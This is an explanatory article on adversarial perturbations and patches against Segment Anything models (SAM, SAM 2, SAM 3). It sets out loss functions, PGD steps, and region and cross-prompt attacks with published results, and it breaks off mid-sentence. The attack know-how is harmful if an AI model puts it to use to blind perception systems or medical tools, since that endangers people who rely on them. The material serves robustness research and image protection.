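# Adversarial attacks on promptable image segmentation models

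## What is a promptable segmentation model, and what counts as attacking it?

Image segmentation means deciding which pixels of an image belong to which object. The result for one object is a mask, a grid with a one wherever the object is and a zero everywhere else. Older systems worked from a fixed list of categories such as "road" or "person". A promptable segmentation model takes an image and a prompt (a click, a box, a rough mask or some words) and returns a mask of whatever the prompt indicates. The best-known examples are Meta's Segment Anything models: SAM (2023), SAM 2 (2024) and SAM 3 (2025). People use them to edit photographs and video, to label training data for other models, and as parts of larger systems in fields such as medical imaging and autonomous driving.

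An adversarial attack on a promptable segmentation model makes small, computed changes to the image. The image looks the same to a person and the user's prompt is ordinary, but the model returns the wrong mask. For example, a user who clicks on a dog might get a mask covering part of the lawn, or an empty mask.

### From pixels to mask in SAM

*Segment Anything* (Kirillov et al., 2023) introduced SAM, a model with three parts: an image encoder, a prompt encoder and a mask decoder. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a man in a red shirt and clicks on the shirt. The image encoder processes the photograph, the prompt encoder processes the click, and the mask decoder uses both outputs to predict which pixels belong to the object the user clicked.

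SAM first rescales the photograph to fit a square of 1024 by 1024 pixels and pads the shorter side. The image encoder, a large vision transformer (a network that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another), converts that square into a grid of 64 by 64 positions with 256 numbers at each. These numbers are the image's features, and the rest of the model uses them as its only information about the image. The encoder runs once per image and doesn't take the click as input, so the features are the same whether the user clicks on the shirt, the face or the wall behind.

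The prompt encoder turns a click into a vector of 256 numbers. It adds an encoding of the click's position to a learned vector that marks the click as foreground ("include this") or background ("leave this out"). A box becomes two vectors, one for its top-left corner and one for its bottom-right. A few small convolutional layers shrink a rough mask to the size of the feature grid, and SAM adds the result to the image features position by position.

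The mask decoder then combines the prompt vectors with the image features, using two layers that pass information in both directions. It enlarges the feature grid to 256 by 256 positions and computes another vector that represents the object the user wants. It multiplies this vector with the features at each position to get a single number, the mask logit. The mask consists of the positions with positive logits, which correspond to probabilities above one half. The decoder needs less than 1% of the encoder's computation, and once the features exist, a web browser can produce a mask in about 50 milliseconds.

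A click on a shirt could mean the shirt or the person wearing it. SAM therefore predicts three masks for a single click and estimates how well each fits its object. An application normally shows the mask with the highest estimate. If the user supplies several prompts, SAM returns only one mask.

Altered pixels can affect the mask only through the encoder's features, which are the same for every prompt. An attacker can therefore target the logits that one prompt produces, or try to corrupt the features without choosing a prompt. Because the model thresholds logits at zero, an attack changes a pixel's label only if it pushes that pixel's logit across zero. Other things being equal, a pixel with a logit of 0.5 is easier to flip than one with a logit of 10.

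SAM 2 extended the same idea to video. It added a memory bank that stores information about the object from earlier frames, so a user can click on an object once and the model follows it through the clip. The mask on each frame then depends on that frame and on the memory of previous ones.

### How words reach the mask

The original SAM accepted text prompts only as an experiment. Mintun and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. They trained a version of SAM with CLIP's vectors for image regions as prompts, then replaced these with CLIP's vectors for phrases at test time. This version could find "a wheel", and when it picked the wrong object, an extra click often corrected it. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (Wang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) calls its performance highly suboptimal, and developers turned to other approaches.

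The simplest of these puts a detector in front of SAM. The detector takes the phrase, finds the object and draws a box around it, and SAM segments the object in the box. Grounded-SAM, which chains the text-conditioned detector Grounding DINO to SAM, is the familiar example. SAM never processes the words. An altered image passes through two networks with separate weights, and a failure in either is enough to ruin the result. For example, if the detector boxes the wrong person, SAM will segment that person accurately.

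Another design connects a language model directly to the mask decoder. *Reasoning Segmentation for Images and Videos* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces this design to LISA, which is built on a multimodal language model, one that reads both images and text. LISA's developers added a token to the model's vocabulary solely to signal a mask. When the model produces this token, LISA passes the token's internal vector to a mask decoder, along with image features from a separate vision encoder such as SAM's. Both the language model and the vision encoder therefore process the image. EVF-SAM works similarly but uses a smaller component, an encoder that processes the image and phrase together and produces the prompt vector for SAM.

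Systems of this kind accept much richer language, including referring expressions such as "the woman on the pedestrian crossing". LISA also takes questions that require inference, such as which object in a kitchen keeps food fresh. However, Shen and colleagues point out that LISA cannot respond that the described object is absent, so it may outline something anyway. A later system, GSVA, added a rejection token for that case.

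*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a segmentation model that processes text prompts itself. Its detector and tracker share an image encoder, which computes features without the prompt, as in SAM. A fusion stage then combines the encoded phrase with those features. The detector searches the combined features with a set of learned queries, each a candidate for one object, and outputs a box, a mask and a score for each candidate. A separate presence token estimates whether the named concept is in the image, and this estimate scales every candidate's score. The tracker follows objects through video, and its design comes from SAM 2.

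SAM 3's main additions to SAM 2 are the concept prompt and the components that process it. A click in SAM 2 selects one object, whereas the phrase "striped cat" in SAM 3 selects every striped cat in the picture, or nothing if there are none. SAM 3 still accepts clicks and boxes for single objects, so "box" now has two meanings. A box used as a visual prompt selects the one object inside it, while a box used as an exemplar selects everything similar, so drawing one around a dog returns all the dogs. Results for "box prompts" on SAM 3 are hard to interpret unless the experimenters specify which kind they used.

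The phrases have to be short. Meta's web page *SAM 3.1* (2026), which announced an update in March of that year, gives "a hardcover book" as a phrase that works and "the second to last book from the right on the top shelf" as one that does not. For longer requests, Carion and colleagues use a multimodal language model to operate SAM 3. The language model proposes noun phrases, inspects the resulting masks and tries again until they fit the request. The March update concerns video tracking speed, and Meta offers it as a drop-in replacement.

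### Adversarial examples and the budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. For images, the attacker usually computes a pattern of small positive and negative numbers, called the perturbation, and adds it to the pixel values. The result must still be a valid image, so the attacker sets any value below black or above white to the nearest allowed value.

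The attacker limits the size of the change to keep it hard to see. Nearly all the work on SAM uses the maximum norm, also called the infinity norm, which measures only the largest change to any single value. Computers commonly store each colour channel of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. A perturbation budget (epsilon) of 8/255 allows each number to change by at most 8, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The budget doesn't limit how many pixels change, and normally almost all of them do. This definition excludes a sticker on a wall or a patch pasted over part of the picture, which changes few pixels by a lot. It also excludes any attack by someone who cannot edit the image file before the model receives it.

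A perturbation budget of 8/255 is conventional, and results at other budgets are not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues use it for their main experiments on SAM 3 and also try 4/255, which they find weak, and 16/255, which they find stronger. *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation*, by Lu, Yang and Wang, uses 8/255 unless stated otherwise, but its showcase images use 12/255 to make the effect more visible.

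### What the attacker wants

The attacker's possible goals differ in which logits must be above or below the threshold of zero. To remove a mask, the attacker drives the logits on the object below zero. To enlarge it, the attacker drives logits outside the object above zero, so that the mask extends into the background. To impose a chosen mask, the attacker must make the logits positive inside the chosen shape and negative everywhere else. Imposing a mask is the most demanding goal because every pixel's logit must have a particular sign, while an empty output is enough for removal.

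Much of the literature covers untargeted attacks, a looser category in which any sufficiently wrong mask counts as success. The method of Lu and colleagues is a partial exception, because it makes the encoder's features resemble those of a warped copy of the photograph, which biases the mask towards the warped shape. However, they judge success by how badly the mask fits the real object, not by how well it fits the warped shape.

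Given a concept prompt, SAM 3 may find no match for the phrase in the image, so an attacker can also try to make the model miss an object that is present or detect one that is absent. Wang and colleagues pursue only the first and treat false positives as a separate threat, because a loss designed to suppress masks makes no sense for a phrase that should produce none.

### What the attacker knows

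In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how each pixel influences the output. This is realistic here because Meta released SAM under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and also published SAM 3's weights. Meta's download page, *SAM 3.1*, offers the newer weights to users who log in and share their contact details. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who has downloaded SAM 3, as does *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026). In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights and must either compute the perturbation on a surrogate model and hope it also works on the target, or repeatedly send images to the target and learn from its responses.

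An attacker may lack the model's weights, the image or the user's prompt. In the easiest setting, the attacker has the weights and the image and knows exactly where the user will click. If the attacker doesn't know the prompt, the perturbation must work against clicks, boxes or phrases that weren't used to compute it (cross-prompt transfer). If the attacker doesn't have the image, as is naturally the case with live video, they must prepare one fixed pattern in advance that works on pictures not yet taken (a universal perturbation). If the attacker doesn't have the weights, the perturbation must work on a different model from the one used to compute it (cross-model transfer). An attack can be strong in one of these respects and useless in another, so a claim that an attack "transfers" needs to specify what it transfers across.

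Lu and colleagues write the hardest version for a known image as a single optimisation problem. For an image I, they look for the perturbation r that minimises

average over models θ and prompts P of IoU( M(I, P; θ), M(I + r, P; θ) ), subject to ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε.

M is the mask that a model returns, and IoU, defined below, is the overlap between two masks. The attacker wants the one small change to the photograph that moves the masks as far as possible from what they would have been, averaged over the models and prompts people might use. Nobody can compute that average exactly, because it includes models that the attacker does not have and may include models that do not exist yet. Practical attacks approximate it with one or a few open models and either a sample of prompts or none.

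The formula comes from work by Lu and colleagues that aims to protect images. They worry that one click is now enough to cut a figure out of an artwork or a photograph and paste it into an advertisement or a fake news picture, and they propose to give images "the right to be unsegmented". The owner would add the perturbation before publishing. Other likely users have harmful aims, such as making a vehicle's perception system or an automated medical measurement miss an object. Researchers also run the same attacks to find out how fragile the models are.

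Someone who perturbs an image to protect it is in some ways at a greater disadvantage than a hostile attacker. A photographer has the image but does not know which model or prompt will be used on it, and cannot revise the perturbation once the file has spread. SAM is also interactive, so someone who sees a bad mask will click again. A perturbation that defeats one click may not defeat five, so success against a single prompt is weak evidence that a published photograph is safe.

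### How to measure the damage

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how much two masks overlap. It is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one, so identical masks score 100% and masks with no pixels in common score 0%. Suppose an object covers 1,000 pixels and the model, given the clean image, returns a mask of 900 pixels, 800 of them on the object. The union is 1,000 + 900 − 800 = 1,100 pixels, so the IoU is 800 / 1,100, or about 73%. The table adds three hypothetical outcomes of an attack on the same object.

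| Output | Pixels in mask | Of these, on the object | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 900 | 800 | 1,100 | 73% |
| Mask shrinks | 200 | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Mask spreads | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20% |
| Mask jumps to another object | 900 | 0 | 1,900 | 0% |

The shrunken mask and the spreading one receive the same IoU, although one attack removed most of the object from the mask and the other added a lot of background to it. A low IoU therefore indicates that the mask is wrong, but not whether it is missing part of the object or including too much background.

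The mean IoU over a test set, mIoU, also hides how much results vary between masks. Lu and colleagues report that their attack, which used the weights of one SAM model, reduced that model's mIoU to 51.5%. The standard deviation was 34 points, so many masks kept a high IoU while others fell to a very low one. They therefore also report the share of masks that fall below a fixed IoU threshold, which was 44% for a threshold of 50% and 21% for a threshold of 10%.

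A model's mIoU under attack should also be compared with its mIoU without the attack. In tests by Carion and colleagues, the original SAM averaged 58.5% after one click and 77.0% after three, without any attack. Much of the shortfall at one click comes from ambiguity, because the model may outline a man when the annotator outlined only his shirt. An attack that leaves SAM at 50% has therefore lowered its mIoU by 8.5 points if the prompt was one click, but by 27 points if it was three.

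IoU suits a prompt for one object. When a phrase can match several objects or none, researchers use mask AP, the average precision of the predicted masks. The evaluator sorts all predictions by score and goes down the list, counting a mask as correct if its IoU with an annotated object passes a threshold and no higher-scored mask has already been matched to that object. AP is the area under the curve of precision (the share of predictions so far that are correct) against recall (the share of annotated objects found so far). The COCO-style version, named after a widely used dataset, averages AP over IoU thresholds from 50% to 95%.

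AP depends on the order of the scores, not their absolute size. If an attack halved every score in the test set, AP would not change, but an application that discards masks scoring under 0.5 would lose all of them. Wang and colleagues apply such a cut-off before computing AP on SAM 3, so in their results a mask whose score falls below it counts as missing. The same attack could look weaker without the cut-off.

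Carion and colleagues designed cgF1 for SAM 3 with this problem in mind. They keep only predictions with a confidence above 0.5 and then multiply two quantities:

cgF1 = 100 × pmF1 × IL_MCC

The factor pmF1 is an F1 score, which balances precision against recall. It measures how well the model finds and outlines objects, using only phrases whose concept is in the image. IL_MCC is a correlation coefficient between −1 and 1 that measures how well the model judges whether the concept is present, regardless of mask quality. On the benchmark that accompanies SAM 3, the unattacked model has a pmF1 of 65.9% and an IL_MCC of 0.82, whose product gives a cgF1 of 54.0. An attack could halve cgF1 by degrading only the outlines or only the presence judgements, and readers could not tell which from cgF1 alone. Computing IL_MCC also requires test phrases for absent concepts. Wang and colleagues have such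 phrases in only two of their five test sets, and for the other three they report AP without cgF1.

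## How is a gradient attack on one known prompt built?

The simplest case is a white-box attack on one known click. Suppose the user will click on a dog, and the attacker wants that click to return an empty mask. The attacker defines a loss, a number that falls as the logits approach the desired ones, then adjusts the pixels to lower it.

### From a target mask to a changed image

Attackers compute the loss from the model's logits, which change smoothly with small changes in the image. The IoU between the current mask and the original one doesn't work as a loss because the model thresholds the logits to produce the mask. A tiny change to a pixel therefore usually leaves the IoU unchanged, and the gradient is zero.

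Next, the attacker computes how each pixel affects the loss L. Backpropagation does this by working backwards from L through the mask decoder and the image encoder to the pixels. Developers use the same procedure to adjust a network's weights during training, but the attacker keeps the weights and the click fixed and adjusts the image. The resulting gradient contains, for every colour value in the image, the rate at which L would change if that value rose slightly.

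If the number for some red value is positive, lowering that value lowers L. The budget limits each value separately, so the attacker gains nothing by changing one value less in order to change another more. As long as L behaves roughly linearly, the best move is to change every value by the full allowance ε in whichever direction lowers L. Only the sign of the gradient matters:

x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x))

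This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Papers on image classification usually write it with a plus sign, as the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) does, because the attacker wants to raise the loss, which measures the model's error.

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

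xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value and keeps the result a valid image. For example, if a red value starts at 120, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, four downward steps bring it to 112. A fifth would bring it to 110, but the projection returns it to 112. If the gradient later changes sign, the value moves up again. Many attackers start from a random point within the budget instead of the original image.

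Madry, Makelov and colleagues made PGD the standard attack through their work on robust training. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), they describe robust training as a problem with two nested parts. The inner part is the attack, which searches for the perturbation with the highest error, and the outer part adjusts the model's weights to lower that error.

### A loss that removes the mask

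Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Attack-SAM*, adapted these methods to SAM in May 2023, soon after the model's release. SAM assigns no category labels, so the usual goal of making a model confuse a dog with a cat doesn't apply. They chose mask removal as the basic goal and used this loss, where yᵢ is the logit of pixel i:

L = Σᵢ ( max(yᵢ, −10) + 10 )²

The loss is zero once every logit is at −10 or below. Zhang and colleagues picked −10 because SAM's background logits are often around that value. Aiming well below zero also leaves a margin, so a slight change doesn't return pixels to the mask. The table compares this clipped loss with an unclipped squared loss for three pixels. The last column is the derivative of the clipped loss, which measures how strongly each pixel contributes to the next step.

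| Logit | Plain squared loss | Clipped squared loss | Derivative of clipped loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | 256 | 256 | 32 |
| −4 | 36 | 36 | 12 |
| −12 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The pixel with a logit of +6 is the only one still in the mask, and it has the most influence. The pixel at −4 is already outside the mask but still contributes to the loss until its logit reaches −10. The two losses differ for the pixel at −12, which clipping removes from the calculation. Under the plain loss, this pixel contributes 4, and the attack would needlessly push its logit back up to −10.

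Clipping the loss made the PGD attack much stronger. With a budget of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255, the plain loss reduced mIoU to 16.4% and the clipped loss reduced it to 4.9%. With FGSM, the two losses performed almost the same, at 48.7% and 48.1%. Zhang and colleagues explain that a single step seldom pushes a logit below −10, so clipping has little effect.

### The first results on SAM

These scores compare SAM's mask on the attacked image with its own mask on the clean image, so the score without an attack is 100%. They measure how much the attack changed SAM's mask, whether or not the original mask was correct. Zhang and colleagues chose the clicks at random and tested each perturbation on the same click they had used to compute it. An mIoU of 4.9% under those conditions means that the original masks had almost completely disappeared.

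To enlarge a mask, they replaced −10 with a positive threshold and clipped from above, so that pixels already over the threshold no longer counted. In their example, a single click then returned the whole image as one mask.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to make the model return masks they chose. They moved and flipped existing masks, and produced circles and squares at random positions in response to a click on a dog. In another example, a click on a dog returned the outline of a cow from a different photograph. Copying a mask to a new place was easier than moving it, because moving it also requires erasing the original. When the target was the mask of another object in the same picture, part of the dog remained, and some of the imposed masks had small stray fragments. They judge that the attack produced the desired mask properly in most cases, but they show this with pictures and give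 no scores, so the evidence for imposing an arbitrary shape is much weaker than the evidence for removing a mask.

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of SAM*, reused the clipped loss with twenty PGD steps and tested click and box prompts at eight budgets. The table gives the mIoU they measured for SAM's largest encoder, again relative to the clean mask.

| Budget | FGSM, click | FGSM, box | PGD, click | PGD, box |
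|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1/255 | 79.3% | 63.4% | 80.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.5/255 | 57.7% | 36.4% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| 1/255 | 52.1% | 29.8% | 17.2% | 3.6% |
| 3/255 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| 8/255 | 46.0% | 27.6% | 1.7% | 1.1% |

Under attack, box prompts scored lower than clicks in 47 of 48 comparisons across three encoder sizes, both attacks and all eight budgets, even though a box gives the model more information about the object. The cause is unclear, but part of the gap may come from the objects, since a click and a box on the same image need not select the same one. At 8/255, PGD destroys nearly every mask for both prompt types, and the difference is visible only at smaller budgets.

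Results at the smallest budgets show the model's sensitivity more than the practical danger. Ordinary image files store pixel values as whole numbers, so a change of 0.1 or 0.3 disappears when the attacker saves the file. A budget of 1/255 allows a change of one whole number, which can survive saving, and PGD already removes most of the mask at that budget.

Qiao and colleagues therefore confirm the main finding of Attack-SAM, but this is not an independent replication because the two papers share several authors and use the same loss. Both date from 2023, and Zhang and colleagues explicitly did not set out to find the strongest attack. Later that year, *Segment (Almost) Nothing* (2023) reported that a prompt-free attack with a budget of 1/255 was enough to substantially alter most of SAM's output when the model segments everything in an image.

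Later researchers have mostly objected to the assumptions. Shen, Li and Wang (2024), in *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models*, call it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows where the user will click. Zhang and colleagues had found that a perturbation computed for one click was much weaker with other clicks. Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust SAM*, still describe the role of prompts as neglected. The scores above apply only to the prompt under attack and can't be assumed to hold for text prompts, which affect the mask through additional components.

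### Pixels that are already wrong

Researchers had met a related difficulty before SAM existed, when attacking older models with a fixed list of categories. These attacks normally tried to increase cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label.

An image classifier predicts one label per image, so an attack raises the loss on the correct label until the prediction flips. A segmentation model makes a separate prediction for every pixel, and the attacker raises the sum of their losses. That sum can keep growing because some pixels become more and more wrong, even while others remain correct.

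For a yes-or-no prediction like SAM's, the size of the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to a pixel's logit is one minus the probability of the correct label. If the model gives one pixel of the dog a 99% probability of being dog, and the attack has already pushed another down to 1%, the derivatives have sizes 0.01 and 0.99. The pixel that the attack has already flipped therefore has 99 times the influence of the one it still has to flip. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) prove in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* that the same pattern holds with many categories.

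Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, addressed this by splitting the loss into a part for pixels that are still right and a part for pixels that are already wrong:

L = (1 − λ) · (loss on right pixels) + λ · (loss on wrong pixels), with λ = (t − 1) / 2T

Here t is the current step and T the total number of steps. In a ten-step attack λ starts at 0, so the first step counts only the pixels that are still right. The right and wrong pixels are weighted 0.75 and 0.25 at step six, and 0.55 and 0.45 at step ten. The wrong pixels have to be included again because a perturbation computed without them can accidentally make them right. Gu and colleagues found that a gradually changing weight lowered mIoU more than leaving out the wrong pixels throughout or using any of the several fixed weights they tested.

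SegPGD left a lower mIoU than ordinary PGD after the same number of steps on two fixed-category models, PSPNet and DeepLabv3, with and without adversarial training (training on attacked images). The reweighting is mild, however. At step six, the correctly classified pixel in the example above has an influence of 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.0075, while the misclassified one has an influence of 0.25 × 0.99 = 0.2475, which is still 33 times as large.

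That may help explain why Croce and colleagues found stronger attacks. On one adversarially trained model at a budget of 12/255, SegPGD left 45.3% of pixels correctly labelled. Cross-entropy that excluded misclassified pixels left 31.5%, and taking the worst result of three attacks with different losses left 28.1%. Testing with SegPGD alone would have considerably overstated this model's robustness.

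Removing wrong pixels altogether worked well, which seems to contradict Gu and colleagues, who found that it works badly. Croce and colleagues acknowledge the same danger, that pixels may switch back and forth, but they allowed 300 steps and used a more elaborate optimiser, which may have kept the problem under control. The gap between their attacks and SegPGD therefore comes from both the optimiser and the loss.

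Neither of these papers tests SAM, and the clipped squared loss already avoids much of the problem because it has a form of reweighting built in. Its derivative shrinks as a pixel moves away from the mask, from 32 at a logit of +6 to 12 at −4 and zero below −10. The derivative of cross-entropy grows instead, so an attacker who uses cross-entropy on SAM's logits needs to add some form of reweighting.

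### Why small changes add up, and where the attack stalls

A square image at SAM's input size has about 3.1 million colour values. Suppose, for illustration, that colour runs from 0 to 1 and that a pixel's logit changes by 0.0001 per unit change in any one value. Changing one value by the full budget of 8/255 then moves the logit by about 0.000003. If the attacker chooses the sign of each change so that they all move the logit in the same direction, the total shift is about 10, enough to take a pixel from +6 to −4. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel and the typical shift is about 0.006.

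*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives this explanation, in which the total effect grows with the number of inputs while the largest change to any one input stays the same. It also fits SAM's tolerance of ordinary noise. When Qiao and colleagues added random noise at the highest of five severity levels, the masks kept an mIoU of 73% in the mode where SAM segments everything in the image.

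Real networks are not linear, though. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks that are linear within small regions of the input space and change slope at the borders. An image and its FGSM version lay in different regions, and the networks were more non-linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation. Adding up aligned changes still explains a short step well, but it cannot fully explain a perturbation that uses the full budget. PGD requires the gradient to be reliable only from one step to the next.

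Qiao and colleagues found that raising the FGSM budget from 1/255 to 8/255 lowered the mIoU for click prompts by only 6.1 points, from 52.1% to 46.0%. PGD lowered it further with a budget of just 0.5/255, so the number of steps mattered more than the size of the budget.

Even a ten-step attack can make a model look much more robust than it is. Gu and colleagues attacked a PSPNet that was adversarially trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. Under ordinary PGD at 8/255, its mIoU was 28.8% after ten steps, 17.3% after twenty and 4.0% after a hundred.

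A poorly chosen loss can also waste steps, as the plain squared loss did on SAM. The relative weight of each pixel in the loss matters because backpropagation adds up the pixels' contributions before PGD takes the sign of the gradient. Multiplying the whole loss by a positive constant makes no difference, because PGD uses only that sign.

The same addition makes vanishing gradients a problem. Suppose the attacker minimises the mask's average probability instead of working on the logits. The gradient of a pixel's probability with respect to its logit is 0.25 at a logit of 0, but about 0.000045 at a logit of 10. An uncertain pixel at 0 therefore has some 5,500 times the influence of a confident pixel at 10, and the attack may never remove the confident part of the object from the mask.

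The model itself can also make gradients uninformative. In gradient masking, adversarial examples exist but the gradient doesn't lead to them. Enlarging the budget is a useful check for this. Croce and colleagues found that their attacks sometimes got stuck at the intended budget but drove accuracy to zero at larger ones, which indicated that the gradients were sound. They therefore ran 30% of the steps at twice the intended budget, 30% at one and a half times and the rest at the intended budget, projecting the image back each time. This almost always worked better than spending the same number of steps at a constant budget or on random restarts.

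### Patches instead of faint noise

The perturbation budget does not apply to patches. The attacker may give pixels any value, but only within a small region of the image. The patch is plainly visible.

Qiao and colleagues tested patches covering between 0.5% and 5% of the image. On a 1024 by 1024 image, the smallest would be a square about 72 pixels wide. They optimised each patch on 500 images to make SAM's output on the patched image differ as much as possible from its output on the clean one, then pasted it into 100 images that they had not used in the optimisation.

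With clicks, the smallest patch left an mIoU of 5.4% and the largest 5.5%. The remaining masks lay mostly on the original object, with a precision of 75% to 93%, but covered only 3% to 7% of it. With boxes, mIoU varied less regularly with patch size. It was 20.8% for the smallest patch, 4.3% for one covering 2% of the image and 15.4% for one covering 3%. Precision was much lower than with clicks, at 25% to 31%, so most of what SAM outlined lay outside the original mask. Qiao and colleagues conclude that patch size matters little, which holds for clicks but is doubtful for boxes.

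The damage comes from the pattern inside the patch rather than from covering part of the image. When random noise hid 10% of an image, SAM's largest version kept an mIoU of 89% with a click prompt. The pattern can ruin the mask of an object elsewhere in the image because the encoder relates distant regions to one another.

The patch scores somewhat favour the attacker because Qiao and colleagues took the lowest mIoU from each of three training runs and averaged those. They also inserted the patches digitally. A printed patch would have to work from different angles and distances and under changing light, and these experiments do not show that it could.

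## Can one altered image defeat prompts the attacker never saw?

An attack on one known click often fails when the user clicks somewhere else. Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph until SAM returned almost nothing for one point, then clicked on a different point in the altered photograph. SAM produced a mask again, and though it was worse than the mask on the clean photograph, much of the mask was still there.

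Attackers have two main ways to make one altered image defeat prompts they never saw. They can compute the perturbation for many prompts at once, or they can ignore prompts and corrupt the features that the image encoder passes to the mask decoder. Both work well against unseen clicks, but unseen boxes are harder to defeat.

### Clicking somewhere else

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the failure occurs because SAM normally outlines something around the clicked point, so a perturbation that removes the mask there may do little elsewhere in the image. To test this, they computed perturbations on more and more points and measured the mask at a point they had left out. The scores are again relative to SAM's mask on the clean image.

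| Points used to compute the attack | mIoU at a different point |
|---|---|
| 1 | 42.3% |
| 100 | 12.5% |
| 400 | 9.7% |

Increasing the number of point prompts from 1 to 100 lowered the mIoU by 30 percentage points, and going from 100 to 400 lowered it by less than 3 more. With 400 prompts, the mIoU was still above the 4.9% that the same team had measured when they used the same click for the attack and the test.

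The distance between the two clicks also matters. Shen and colleagues ran the one-point attack at the centre of a rectangle a third as wide and a third as high as the image, then clicked at a random point inside that rectangle. At a budget of 8/255, the mIoU was 4.3%. The two experiments may differ in other ways, but a likely reason for the gap is that nearby clicks often select the same object, whose mask the attack has already removed. The 42.3% is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a user clicks on a different part of the same object.

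### A grid of points over one object

The method that Shen and colleagues propose, the sampling-based region attack (S-RA), aims to hide one object from any click on it. The attacker draws a rectangle around the object and tries to make SAM return an empty mask wherever the user clicks inside it. Ideally, the attacker would minimise the average loss over every point in the rectangle. This would take too much computation, because even a small rectangle contains tens of thousands of pixels, so S-RA uses an evenly spaced grid of m by n points:

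L_region = (1 / mn) · Σₚ L(x + r, p)

Here x is the image, r the perturbation and p a point on the grid. L is the clipped squared loss from Attack-SAM. PGD lowers the average loss the same way it would lower the loss for a single click.

Shen and colleagues tested S-RA with the smallest of SAM's three encoders on 200 images from SA-1B, the dataset Meta used to train SAM. They clicked at random points in the rectangle, and these points were unlikely to lie on the grid. The table gives the mIoU relative to the clean mask.

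| Budget | Attack on the centre point | Attack on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 20.6% | 3.0% |
| 4/255 | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| 8/255 | 4.3% | 1.5% |
| 16/255 | 3.7% | 1.3% |

The grid helps most when the budget is small. At 2/255 it lowers the mIoU by almost 18 points more than the centre-point attack does, but at 8/255 the difference is less than 3 points, because the simpler attack has already removed most of the mask. S-RA therefore adds little for an attacker who has the model's weights, accepts the conventional budget and cares about only one small region.

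A denser grid makes the attack stronger, at least in the version that Shen and colleagues designed for models with hidden weights. The mIoU fell from 12.7% to 9.0% when the spacing between grid points was reduced from 80 pixels to 50. In a 400-by-400-pixel square, that change would increase the number of points from 25 to 64.

Their pictures also show SAM still segmenting objects outside the rectangle. In one, SAM can no longer separate a corgi from its surroundings, while the rest of the scene appears unaffected. However, the loss doesn't penalise changes to other masks, so a perturbation computed for the corgi could also damage the mask of a person beside it. An attacker who needs the other masks intact could add such a penalty, and would then have to check the result with clicks outside the rectangle.

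### Features that clicks and boxes share

S-RA covers only clicks. Long and colleagues looked for a single perturbation that would defeat both a click and a box. Their attack uses one prompt of each type to find which of the encoder's features matter most, then attacks those features directly instead of averaging a loss over the prompts.

Each of the encoder's 256 channels is a map of one feature across the image. Long and colleagues set one channel to zero, run the decoder with the click and measure how much its output changes. They repeat this for every channel, and then do the same with the box. This gives two lists of the five most influential channels, and the attack keeps only those that appear in both. If C is the set of shared channels and fᵢ(x) is channel i for image x, the loss is:

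L = average over i in C of MSE( −fᵢ(x), fᵢ(x + r) )

MSE is the mean squared error, which is zero when the two maps are identical. The attack therefore tries to reverse the sign of the chosen features. If one of them is 0.8 on the clean image, the target is −0.8. (The update rule printed in the paper adds the sign of the gradient, which would raise this loss, but the description implies that the attacker lowers it.)

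Long and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the masks produced from the click and from the box both have an IoU below 50% with their clean versions. They compared their method with attacks computed on the click alone and on the box alone, using the same budget and number of steps for all three. The table shows the success rates on three image datasets with a budget of 16/255.

| Attack | SAM: COCO | SAM: VOC | SAM: SA-1B | SAM 2: COCO | SAM 2: VOC | SAM 2: SA-1B |
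|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click only | 11.4% | 8.3% | 3.3% | 5.9% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Box only | 35.7% | 44.4% | 44.5% | 18.5% | 20.0% | 21.5% |
| Shared features | 60.2% | 62.9% | 75.6% | 32.8% | 34.4% | 36.9% |

Attacks computed for the click alone almost never defeat both the click and the box. Attacks computed for the box alone do so much more often, so attacks appear to transfer better from box to click than from click to box. The success rate isn't conclusive evidence of this, because an attack also fails the test if it doesn't defeat the prompt it was computed for.

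The advantage of the shared-feature attack depends heavily on its budget of 16/255, which is twice the usual one. At 8/255, its success rate on SAM was 36.2% on SA-1B, compared with 33.4% for the box-only attack. On COCO, the rates were 15.7% and 12.8%. The gap was sizeable only on VOC, where the rates were 30.3% and 19.1%.

The comparison also leaves out the obvious alternative of skipping channel selection and distorting all 256 channels. Long and colleagues use the prompts only to choose at most five channels, and the gradient never passes through the decoder. The success rates above don't show whether distorting the selected channels works better than distorting all of them.

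### Attacking the image encoder alone

In *Segment (Almost) Nothing*, Croce and Hein take that simpler route. They leave the prompts out completely and look for a perturbation that moves the encoder's output as far as possible from what it was:

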